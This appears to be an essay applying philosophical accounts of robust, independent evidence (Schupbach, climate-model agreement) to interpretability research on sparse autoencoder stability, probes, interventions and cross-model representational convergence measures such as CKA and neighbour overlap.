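Wrong assumptions about how a shared source errs can lead to enormous overconfidence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a collection of photographs represents the world accurately on some point, and that if it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that it produces a particular misleading feature. Ten networks learn from the collection, and all have the feature. If we assume that a misleading collection would produce the feature independently in each network, the agreement favours the feature's being true to the world by about 4,100 to 1. If we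 assume that it would have the same effect on every network, the agreement favours this by only 9 to 1. For language models, researchers can roughly estimate how much bias the models share from how often they make the same mistakes.

### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach thinks that definitions based on probabilistic independence miss what scientists are doing when they vary their methods. Robert Brown first saw Brownian motion in pollen from the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella*. He then tried other kinds of pollen and later inorganic dust, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were very similar. In each, he put small particles in water and looked at them through a microscope, so a problem with the water or the lighting could have affected them all.

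The experiments weren't conditionally independent either. If molecules don't cause the movement, something in the pollen might, and then seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that the next will too, so the second of the two equations fails. Yet testing each new material seems to have been exactly the right way to strengthen the argument.

On Schupbach's account, a new way of detecting a result is useful if the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again, while a rival we haven't yet ruled out leads us to expect a different one. A set of detections is diverse if we can order them so that each one rules out a rival that the earlier ones left open. In the case of Brownian motion, seeing the movement in other kinds of pollen ruled out the peculiar shape of the *Clarkia* grains as the cause, and seeing it in a fragment of the Sphinx ruled out a vital force in living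 matter.

Suppose that after several experiments with pollen, the molecular explanation has a probability of 30%, a vital force has 50%, and all other explanations have 20%. Suppose also that if one of those other explanations is right, any new material has a 50% chance of moving. Another kind of pollen would almost certainly move if either molecules or a vital force were responsible, so seeing it move raises the probability of the molecular explanation only from 30% to 33%. But stone dust shouldn't move if the cause is a vital force, so seeing it move raises the probability from 30% to 75%. Schupbach shows that the gain from ruling out a rival explanation depends mainly on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

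We can use the same test to choose which network to train next. If several image networks have curve detectors, someone might suspect that the detectors formed because the training photographs are full of wheels, cups and other manufactured objects. We could address this suspicion by training a network on pictures of forests, even if its design was the same, but not by training a new design on the same photographs.

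In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach credits Paul Horwich with the idea that diverse evidence tends to rule out the most plausible competing hypotheses. Fitelson objected that this describes an effect of diversity rather than diversity itself. Stegenga and Menon disagree with Schupbach about how much his examples show. They defend conditional independence as a good account of one kind of independent evidence, but agree that it doesn't fully explain why people find agreement between lines of evidence convincing.

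These two approaches are compatible. If we can estimate the probabilities, we can use conditional independence to combine results we already have. Schupbach's account helps us decide what to do next, and it requires only a plausible rival and a test that could count against it. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the rival first. For example, the biologists who modelled group selection varied most of their assumptions, but not the ones they hadn't thought to question.

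### Climate models as a hard case

Climate models are a hard case for all these definitions. A global model divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically 50 to 100 kilometres across. Clouds are much smaller, so modellers approximate their effect from the average conditions in each box. There are several ways to do this, and nobody knows which is best. Research groups therefore compare the results of many models. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement between models.

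But the groups that build these climate models borrow code from one another, and many of the models make the same simplifying assumptions, so they aren't separate attempts to describe the climate. Suppose twenty models come from four families, and each family's code has a 20% chance of containing a fault that produces a particular result. If the faults are unconnected, the chance that all twenty models give the result because of them is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Counting the models as twenty separate sources would wrongly put this chance at 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion. A doubtful assumption common to all four families would add a risk that more models of the same kind couldn't reduce. The philosopher Wendy Parker concluded in 2011 that agreement among the climate models of the time didn't by itself justify much more confidence in their predictions.

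Eric Winsberg has argued that Schupbach's account can explain why agreement between climate models is valuable. Suppose that a model predicts more than 2 °C of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. A sceptic suggests that the prediction results from how the model represents clouds. If another model represents clouds differently and makes the same prediction, the sceptic's explanation looks much less likely.

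Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, thinks this moves too quickly from models to the world. Molecules can explain why grains move in every experiment, but explaining why two climate models give the same answer takes both a fact about the climate and the claim that the models are good enough to detect it, and not merely by luck. Harris argues that when the models make incompatible assumptions, this explanation and a suitable rival are never both available.

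Harris considers three views a scientist might hold about the difference between the cloud schemes. A scientist who thinks the difference matters believes that at most one of the models can be right for a good reason, so it's impossible that both are good enough. A scientist who thinks it doesn't matter already expects the models to agree, so the second result can't rule anything out. Harris compares this to questioning a room full of people who have all promised to give the same answer. According to Harris, a scientist who isn't sure whether the difference matters is undecided between these two positions, and neither fits Schupbach's account.

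The argument about the uncertain scientist seems wrong. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that the cloud schemes make no difference and both models are good enough, and a 30% chance that the schemes make no difference and both models are wrong for some shared reason. The remaining 30% is the chance that the prediction depends on the first scheme, in which case the second model's prediction will differ. If the two predictions match, she can rule out that last possibility, and the chance that both models are good enough rises from 40% to 57%, as it should on Schupbach's account.

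However, the chance of a shared error also rises, from 30% to 43%, because the agreement rules out one rival explanation without changing the relative probabilities of the other two. So Harris's caution about climate models is reasonable even if her argument against Schupbach fails.

Harris accepts a more practical objection from Ryan O'Loughlin but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Real climate models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which rival explanation a comparison between them rules out. The same problem arises with large language models from different companies, which may differ in size, design and training data. It is most serious when two models disagree, because any of the differences could be responsible. When they agree, the agreement counts to some extent against every explanation that depends on something only one of them has, but not against explanations that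 depend on what they share.

Harris suggests another reason to value agreement. Suppose exactly one person in a room saw a murder and the others can only guess. If they all name the same suspect without colluding, the witness must have named that suspect too. Similarly, when many different models agree, it is more likely that one of them is adequate and shares the agreed prediction. But this works only if the models cover a good range of the serious possibilities, and nobody can be sure that today's climate models do.

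Some differences between models also matter more than others, so counting them isn't enough. Harris points out that two broadly similar models may treat clouds very differently, and so cover more of the important uncertainty than two models that differ a great deal in less important ways. Similarly, one difference in training data between networks may matter more than several differences in design.

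## Agreement among methods applied to one network

Perrin had many ways of measuring one quantity. The closest parallel in interpretability is to look for one feature in one network with several tools. If the network really computes with a certain direction, researchers should find it with different tools, and find it again when they rerun the same tool. They have tested both expectations, with mixed results.

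### What each method measures

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents truth, for example, a researcher can collect its activations for many true and false sentences and fit weights that separate the two groups. These weights define a direction in activation space. The probe's accuracy measures how well someone can predict the concept from the activations. But Barez and colleagues warn that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. Even if a probe detects the right property, its accuracy does not show that later layers use it.

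An SAE needs no labels, and measures only how useful a direction is for rebuilding the activations. An *intervention* changes the activations and measures what happens to the output. A researcher might remove a direction (*ablation*) or copy in activations from a different input (*patching*). Of the three methods, only intervention tests whether the model uses a direction, but it has errors of its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but finches with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other parts of the brain. The opposite error can occur in language models, where a part the model normally relies on may look unimportant because later parts partly make up for its removal.

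These differences are useful to a realist. A probe and an SAE can both pick up a trace that the network never uses, but an intervention should show that it is unused. For example, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes with access to a whole layer's activations were almost perfectly accurate at every layer of two models that handle both images and text. An intervention along a single direction at a key layer worked as intended in one model, Chameleon-7B, but not in the other, BAGEL, even when the researchers changed several directions together.

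Researchers also usually apply the three methods to the same layer and similar text, and assume that features are directions. This assumption may be wrong for some features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions evidence that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, arranges the days of the week in a ring. If the network uses this ring, then a probe, an SAE and an ablation that each describe it with single directions could agree and all be misleading.

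*Position* (2026), a review of causal claims in interpretability research, lists further assumptions behind each method. Work with SAEs assumes that training recovers the network's own directions and not an arbitrary rotation of them. Patching assumes that the change doesn't activate a normally dormant circuit. Retraining the SAE is a direct way to check the first assumption.

### Training the same tool twice

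Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same network. In their main test, both SAEs saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed differed. An SAE's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match the features of one SAE with those of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the *cosine*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

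Each SAE feature has a direction for rebuilding the activations and a separate set of weights for detecting the feature. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if comparing directions and comparing weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

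Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these "orphans" were easy to interpret, so a feature can make good sense to a human reader and still not reappear when someone retrains the SAE. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description did well when tested on new text.

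Stability also depends on the type of SAE. *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input, were the least stable in this study. Older SAEs, which instead penalise the sum of the feature strengths, were more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of the older type, found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, where they report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on a language model. But the two results are less opposed than they seem, because this score is an average over matched features, not the share that pass a threshold. If 60% of the features matched at 0.98 and the other 40% at 0.53, the average would be 0.80 even though 40% of the features had no close partner.

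Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at individual features instead of overall scores. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the activations at one layer of GPT-2, and checked how often each feature of one run reappeared in the other 95. They also required a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match, but compared only the rebuilding directions. About 52% of the features were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were *unstable* and reappeared in at most 5%.

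This is strong evidence that the stable features aren't due to chance. GPT-2's layers have 768 dimensions, and the cosine of two random directions in that many dimensions is usually within about 0.04 of zero. A match at a cosine of 0.7 is a bit like Perrin's agreement on a number, since the direction could have been almost anything. But all 96 runs used the same network, text and kind of SAE, so their agreement can't rule out what Wimsatt called method bias.

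The stable features also mattered more to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's version of them, leaving out some of the features, and measured how much worse the network predicted the next piece of text. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers left out four of them for every stable one. Leaving out the stable features still worsened the predictions much more. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

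After training on 10 billion pieces of text, about 8% of the features were still unstable. SAEs of the older type had almost no unstable features, but at similar sparsity they accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer type. An engineer can therefore get a more repeatable list of features by accepting a less accurate reconstruction, which is a reason not to treat repeatability alone as a measure of truth.

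### Agreeing on a plane but not on its directions

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may still have captured the same information in a different way. Suppose that part of a network's activity lies in a plane, and that two runs of an SAE each describe it with three directions:

| | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
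| Run B | (0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) |

The directions in each run are 120 degrees apart, and rotating run A's directions by 60 degrees gives run B's. The cosine between any direction from run A and any direction from run B is therefore at most 0.5, so a researcher who required a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match would say that the runs had nothing in common.

Yet both lists can rebuild any point in the plane using only the non-negative strengths that SAEs allow. Run A rebuilds the point (3, 0) with a strength of 3 on its first direction. Run B rebuilds it with a strength of 3 on both its first and third directions, since 3 × (0.5, 0.87) + 3 × (0.5, −0.87) = (3, 0). For the point (1.5, 2.6), run B needs one direction and run A needs two.

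If the activations are spread evenly in all directions round the plane, neither list is better, and which one an SAE learns will depend on the seed. If most of them lie along run A's three directions, run A's list is sparser, and training should favour it whatever the seed. So repeated training can reveal individual directions, but only if the network's activations are concentrated along them.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs filled roughly the same region, or *subspace*, of the activation space.

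This recurrence is less impressive than the recurrence of a direction. By the researchers' measure, the subspace of unstable features takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

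In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features in crowded regions tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, since there are more ways to divide up a crowded region. They trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m with three seeds and measured how close each feature was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. When they compared a stable feature with an unstable one, the stable feature was the more crowded of the two about 82% of the time. Comparing how often the features were active identified the stable one only 61% of the time.

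A sceptic could say that features in crowded regions pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour instead of their true counterpart. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) raises the related concern that comparing directions tests only the geometry, while a separate part of the SAE determines when a feature is active.

Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features were active on the same text. They were, with a typical correlation of 0.90, which rose to 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the list. The typical correlation for the second-best match was no higher than 0.03. The stable features seem to be the same features in each run rather than arbitrary directions from a shared subspace. This is compatible with Gerasimov's explanation, which concerns the features that fail to match. However, Lim and colleagues gave every run its data in the same order, which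 probably made matching easier, and they didn't test whether matched features serve the same function in the network.

### Why a bigger list doesn't settle the matter

An SAE's designer also chooses how many features it can have. If networks had one true list of features, we might expect a large enough SAE to find it. Leask and colleagues call a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete, and made of units that can't be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features, and found that the smaller lists were incomplete and the larger ones contained combinations of simpler features.

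One test for completeness involved moving features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction had added something new, while one that made it worse had mostly duplicated features already in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and features like these tended to improve the reconstruction. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure".

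The preference for sparsity causes the trouble with larger lists. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own feature, such as "blue square". Only one feature is then active for each picture instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours the longer list. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* puts it, we recover "what the objective and its inductive biases reward", and not necessarily the true features.

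Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a large one. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, another language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

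This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the large one's directions, and any SAE will break its input into parts, whether or not those parts are natural. The resemblance to smaller SAEs is better evidence, but it could come from the method, since those are also SAEs.

The choice between the lists may still be meaningful. If a later layer responds to blue things of every shape, that is a good reason to count "blue" as a part of the network. If another layer responds only to blue squares, the combination "blue square" may be a part as well. To find out, we would have to look at how the network uses its activations, which neither SAE was trained to predict.

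### Checks for false positives

An SAE has so many features that some will seem meaningful by chance. If a researcher tests 32,000 features for a link with some topic, and none has one, about 1,600 will still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to control this problem. He started with the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M and about 4,000 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each feature, he made an artificial copy with similar correlations to the other features but no connection of its own with the labels. He then trained a classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 features and copies. If a real feature was no more useful than its copy, its apparent link with the labels was probably an accident.

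The copies also show how many mistakes to expect. Enkhbayar chose the smallest margin t for which

(1 + number of copies that beat their originals by at least t) / (number of originals that beat their copies by at least t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar selected 129 features, so at most 11 copies can have beaten their originals by the same margin. On average, at most about 10% of features selected this way should be false positives, provided the copies imitate the features well. He used a bell-shaped distribution for the copies, which only roughly fits features that are often zero.

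He interprets the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but this goes too far. A feature that responds to the names of actors might be irrelevant to whether a review is positive and still be an important part of the network. The labels also came from people rather than from the network's output, so the method is a more careful kind of probe, which tests whether a selected feature carries information about sentiment, not whether the network uses it.

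*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a different sort of false positive. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights at random. Several of its activation patterns appeared to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

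Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove those correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn from that. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a network of the same design that has random weights, rather than with chance.

SAEs also need this comparison with a random network, since other researchers have found features that look interpretable in such networks. Gerasimov and colleagues made the comparison for GPT-2. On the random network, automatic descriptions of the SAE's features could still score well, but the share of stable features collapsed. This is one of the best results for the realist, because it shows that the stability depends on something GPT-2 learned rather than on repeated SAE training alone.

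### When the intervention borrows the SAE's direction

Agreement between an SAE and an intervention looks like the best candidate for Perrin's kind of evidence. The SAE yields a direction without using the network's output, and the intervention tests whether the output depends on that direction.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared all three methods on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each lined up with a truth probe, and again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each ranking had 12 in common, a small overlap but far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

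The researchers then removed sets of 16 features from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of the statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on one set of statements and tested them on another, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. A larger effect from the shared features was to be expected, since they were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them. But the features that ranked high only on the probe's list still had a much larger effect than random ones, so what the probe detected was at least partly related to what the model used.

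But these interventions weren't independent of the SAE. To remove a set of features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted their contributions from the activations h:

new h = h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)

Each strength f and direction d came from the SAE. If the answer changes, we learn that it depends on something along those directions, but not that the SAE divided up the activations the way the network does.

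For example, suppose the activation in the plane is (3, 0) and later layers respond only to the first number. Removing run A's first feature reduces that number from 3 to 0. Removing run B's first feature subtracts 3 × (0.5, 0.87) from the activation, which reduces the first number to 1.5. Both changes could affect the output, while removing a random direction in a layer with hundreds of dimensions would do almost nothing. So both features would pass the test, although the two lists have no directions in common.

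This kind of intervention is good evidence against the idea that the SAE has found a trace the network doesn't use, but weak evidence against the idea that the true direction is a different one nearby. To test the second idea, a researcher could compare the SAE's direction with others in the same subspace. In this example, removing (1, 0) has twice the effect of removing run B's feature, which favours run A. A researcher could also check whether another source, such as a probe trained on different text, gives the same direction.

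### Many explanations for one small network

Several explanations of a network can fit even perfect results from interventions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough for them to check a vast number of explanations of how it worked. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Simple logical steps can do this in more than one way. For instance, the network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

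The researchers first looked for circuits that could do the whole task alone. They found 85 that did it perfectly, and each had, on average, more than 500 possible interpretations as a series of logical steps. Next they took two methods of solving the task and looked for places where the network might carry them out. An explanation passed if changing the activations always had the effect that the method predicted. They found 159 that passed, including some for each method. When they repeated the search on many small networks, fewer than 2% contained exactly one such explanation.

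These networks are tiny, and the problem might be less severe in networks that learn more tasks. The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on more tasks, up to four. But size alone didn't help. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

A realist can accept that a network may contain two circuits that are each sufficient for a task, since both would be real parts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and suggests more targeted interventions to address it. Two incompatible accounts of what the same neurons do are harder for a realist to accept. In that case, passing the test shows that an account predicts the effects of the interventions used well enough, but not that it is the only one that does.

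There is therefore quite strong evidence that a trained network contains structure that it uses and that the tools didn't create. There is also fairly good evidence that a particular direction is real if it reappears across many seeds, is missing from a random network, and affects the output more than nearby directions do. The evidence is weak for an arbitrary entry on one SAE's list. Paulo and Belrose go further and treat the whole list as a useful way to divide up the activations, which is close to instrumentalism.

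This evidence concerns only one network, however good it becomes. It also supports the claim that the direction is real, but not that its label is correct. The picture agency's logo detector could pass all these tests even if a researcher had labeled it "horse".

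## Agreement among separately trained networks

The first premise of the convergence argument is that separately trained networks contain the same features. Experiments on a single network can't establish this. To test it, researchers have to decide what counts as the same feature in two networks whose neurons have no common order and may differ in number. They have tried several measures, which can give very different results for the same two networks.

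### Four measures of agreement

The most direct approach is to match neurons. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records every neuron's responses, and calculates the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other. If both networks have m neurons, the score for a one-to-one pairing is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

where r₁ is the correlation between the first network's neuron 1 and its partner, and so on. The researcher reports the pairing with the highest score. A score of 1 means that the second network has the same neurons in a different order, at least as far as those inputs can reveal. Anything less is ambiguous, since a fur detector and a dog detector can also be highly correlated.

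The second measure matches SAE features instead of neurons. Researchers train an SAE on each network and correlate the features' activations on the same inputs. They can't compare the features' directions, as they can within one network, because the two networks have different neurons.

The other two measures ignore individual features and compare how the networks arrange a set of inputs. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) starts with a table for each network that records how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. It then calculates the cosine between the two tables. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give an equivalent formula for the most common version:

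CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X contains the first network's activations, with a row for each input, a column for each neuron, and each neuron's average subtracted. Y is the same for the second network. For each pair of neurons, one from each network, XᵀY contains the sum of the products of their activations across inputs. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and if each network has only one neuron, it is the square of the correlation between the two neurons.

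The fourth measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input i, the researcher lists the k other inputs whose activations are closest to it in the first network, and does the same for the second. The score is the average, over all inputs, of

(number of inputs on both lists) / k

If two networks are unrelated, an input on the first list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on the second, where n is the number of inputs. The score expected by chance is therefore k/(n − 1), which is just under 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

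Researchers can also use CKA and neighbour overlap to compare an image network with a language model. They give pictures to the image network and the captions to the language model, and treat each picture and its caption as one input.

### How the measures come apart

Suppose network A has 16 neurons, each responding to a different one of 16 unrelated features. Network B has the same 16 features, but each of its neurons adds up all 16 with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. With a suitable choice of signs, B's activations are a rotation of A's. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1. But if the features vary equally, no neuron in B has a correlation of more than 1/√16 = 0.25 with any neuron in A. If only a few features are active at a time, a perfect SAE could recover the same 16 features from both networks, with a correlation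 of 1 between matching features.

CKA and neighbour overlap can also disagree with each other. Here are the activations of two invented networks with one neuron each, for two pictures of each kind of thing:

| | Cats | Dogs | Lorries | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 | 30, 31 |
| Network B | 10, 11 | 30, 31 | 0, 1 | 20, 21 |

In both networks, the nearest neighbour of each picture is the other picture of the same thing, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But the networks put the four groups in such different orders that the correlation is 0.002 and CKA is practically zero.

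For the opposite result, suppose both networks put the groups in the same order, 100 units apart. Each group contains ten pictures packed into ten units, and each network arranges those ten in its own random order. CKA is above 0.99 because it depends mostly on the large gaps between the groups, but only about one picture in nine has the same nearest neighbour in both networks.

### From matched neurons to the Platonic hypothesis

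The early studies looked for matching neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and matched their neurons by correlation. Some features, but not all, appeared reliably in several copies. They also found groups of neurons that spanned the same subspace in different networks even though the individual neurons did not match, much as in the rotated network above.

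In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained with five different seeds. They correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% of the neurons had consistent counterparts in the other models, a lower figure than many realists might have hoped for. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation. This is good evidence that some individual features recur, but the remaining neurons could represent different features or the same features in different mixtures.

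In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate the features that individual neurons mix together. They matched SAE features from different language models by correlation, then compared how each model arranged its matched features, and found that the arrangements were significantly similar. This is a looser kind of agreement than a shared list of features, because two sets of features can have similar arrangements even if many of the individual pairs are poor matches.

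Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, moved the discussion from features to whole representations. They argued that networks become more alike as they improve, and that the distances between inputs in image and language models become more similar as the models grow. Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image network with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and found that the overlap rose with the language model's ability.

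The overlap was much larger than chance would produce, but a long way from a shared representation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 on these pictures for one such pair, the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. This means that the two had an average of 1.35 of ten neighbours in common, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

### Inflated scores

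Huh and colleagues had less success with CKA, which showed "a very weak trend of alignment between models" (quoted in Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*). Gröger and colleagues found that CKA rose steadily with language models' ability, but they argue that the rise came largely from the models' size.

Wide networks can have a high CKA even if they have nothing in common. In a space with many dimensions, random activations for different inputs are nearly at right angles, so a network's similarity table has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. The tables of two unrelated networks therefore look alike. If both networks have d neurons that produce only random noise, their expected CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.11 for networks of 128 neurons and 0.5 for networks of 1,024. Real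 activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

Depth inflates the scores too, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two ten-layer networks allow 100 comparisons, while networks with 25 and 40 layers allow 1,000. If the scores varied independently by chance, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper networks still have an advantage.

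Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairings. They give each picture another picture's caption, repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this a few hundred times. The shuffled scores show how high unrelated pairings can go. If the observed score is s, and only 5% of scores exceed a threshold t, the calibrated score is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

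or zero if s is below t. For example, a pair of wide networks with a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 gets a calibrated score of 0.2. A narrower pair with a score of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1 gets 0.22, so it overtakes the wide pair although its raw score was only half as high.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of overall shape, which rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near which, but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

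### A problem with the correction

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can hide real agreement. It uses one threshold for the best match among all the layers, and that threshold tends to depend on the layers with the most inflated scores, even if the best match is elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, one pair of layers scores 0.40 and would score 0.10 after shuffling, while another scores 0.38 and would score 0.35 after shuffling. The best score is 0.40 and the threshold is about 0.35, so the calibrated score is only 0.08. Calibrated on its own, the first pair would score 0.33.

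This can change the conclusion about larger models. Shi and colleagues measured each trend as a rank correlation with model size, which is 1 if every larger model scores higher and −1 if every larger model scores lower. Calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for the Pythia family. When they fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

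They conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question. That seems right, and their evidence doesn't establish such convergence. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1, too few to rule out chance. The results also depended heavily on how they prepared the activations. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models, a simpler way of scaling the activations reversed both trends, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the finding that neighbours increasingly agree depends on technical choices unrelated to the networks.

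### Close neighbours and distant ones

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other car, so two networks will share that neighbour even if they represent cars quite differently. Koepke and colleagues give an example from a larger collection with many cars, where an image network and a language model produce different but sensible neighbours. The image network's is a car in the same pose, and the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

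When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one. These scores are still far above chance, which also fell, but the close neighbours in the two networks are almost entirely different. The overlap was much steadier when the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently. They also found that the rise with language models' ability levelled off for recent models.

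This result changes what "local" means in Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1% of the collection, which might include birds as different as herons and penguins.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. Two networks can agree at one scale and disagree at another, so neither score is the true one. The disagreement about close neighbours is still real, though, and evidence for a fine-grained feature requires agreement at a fine scale.

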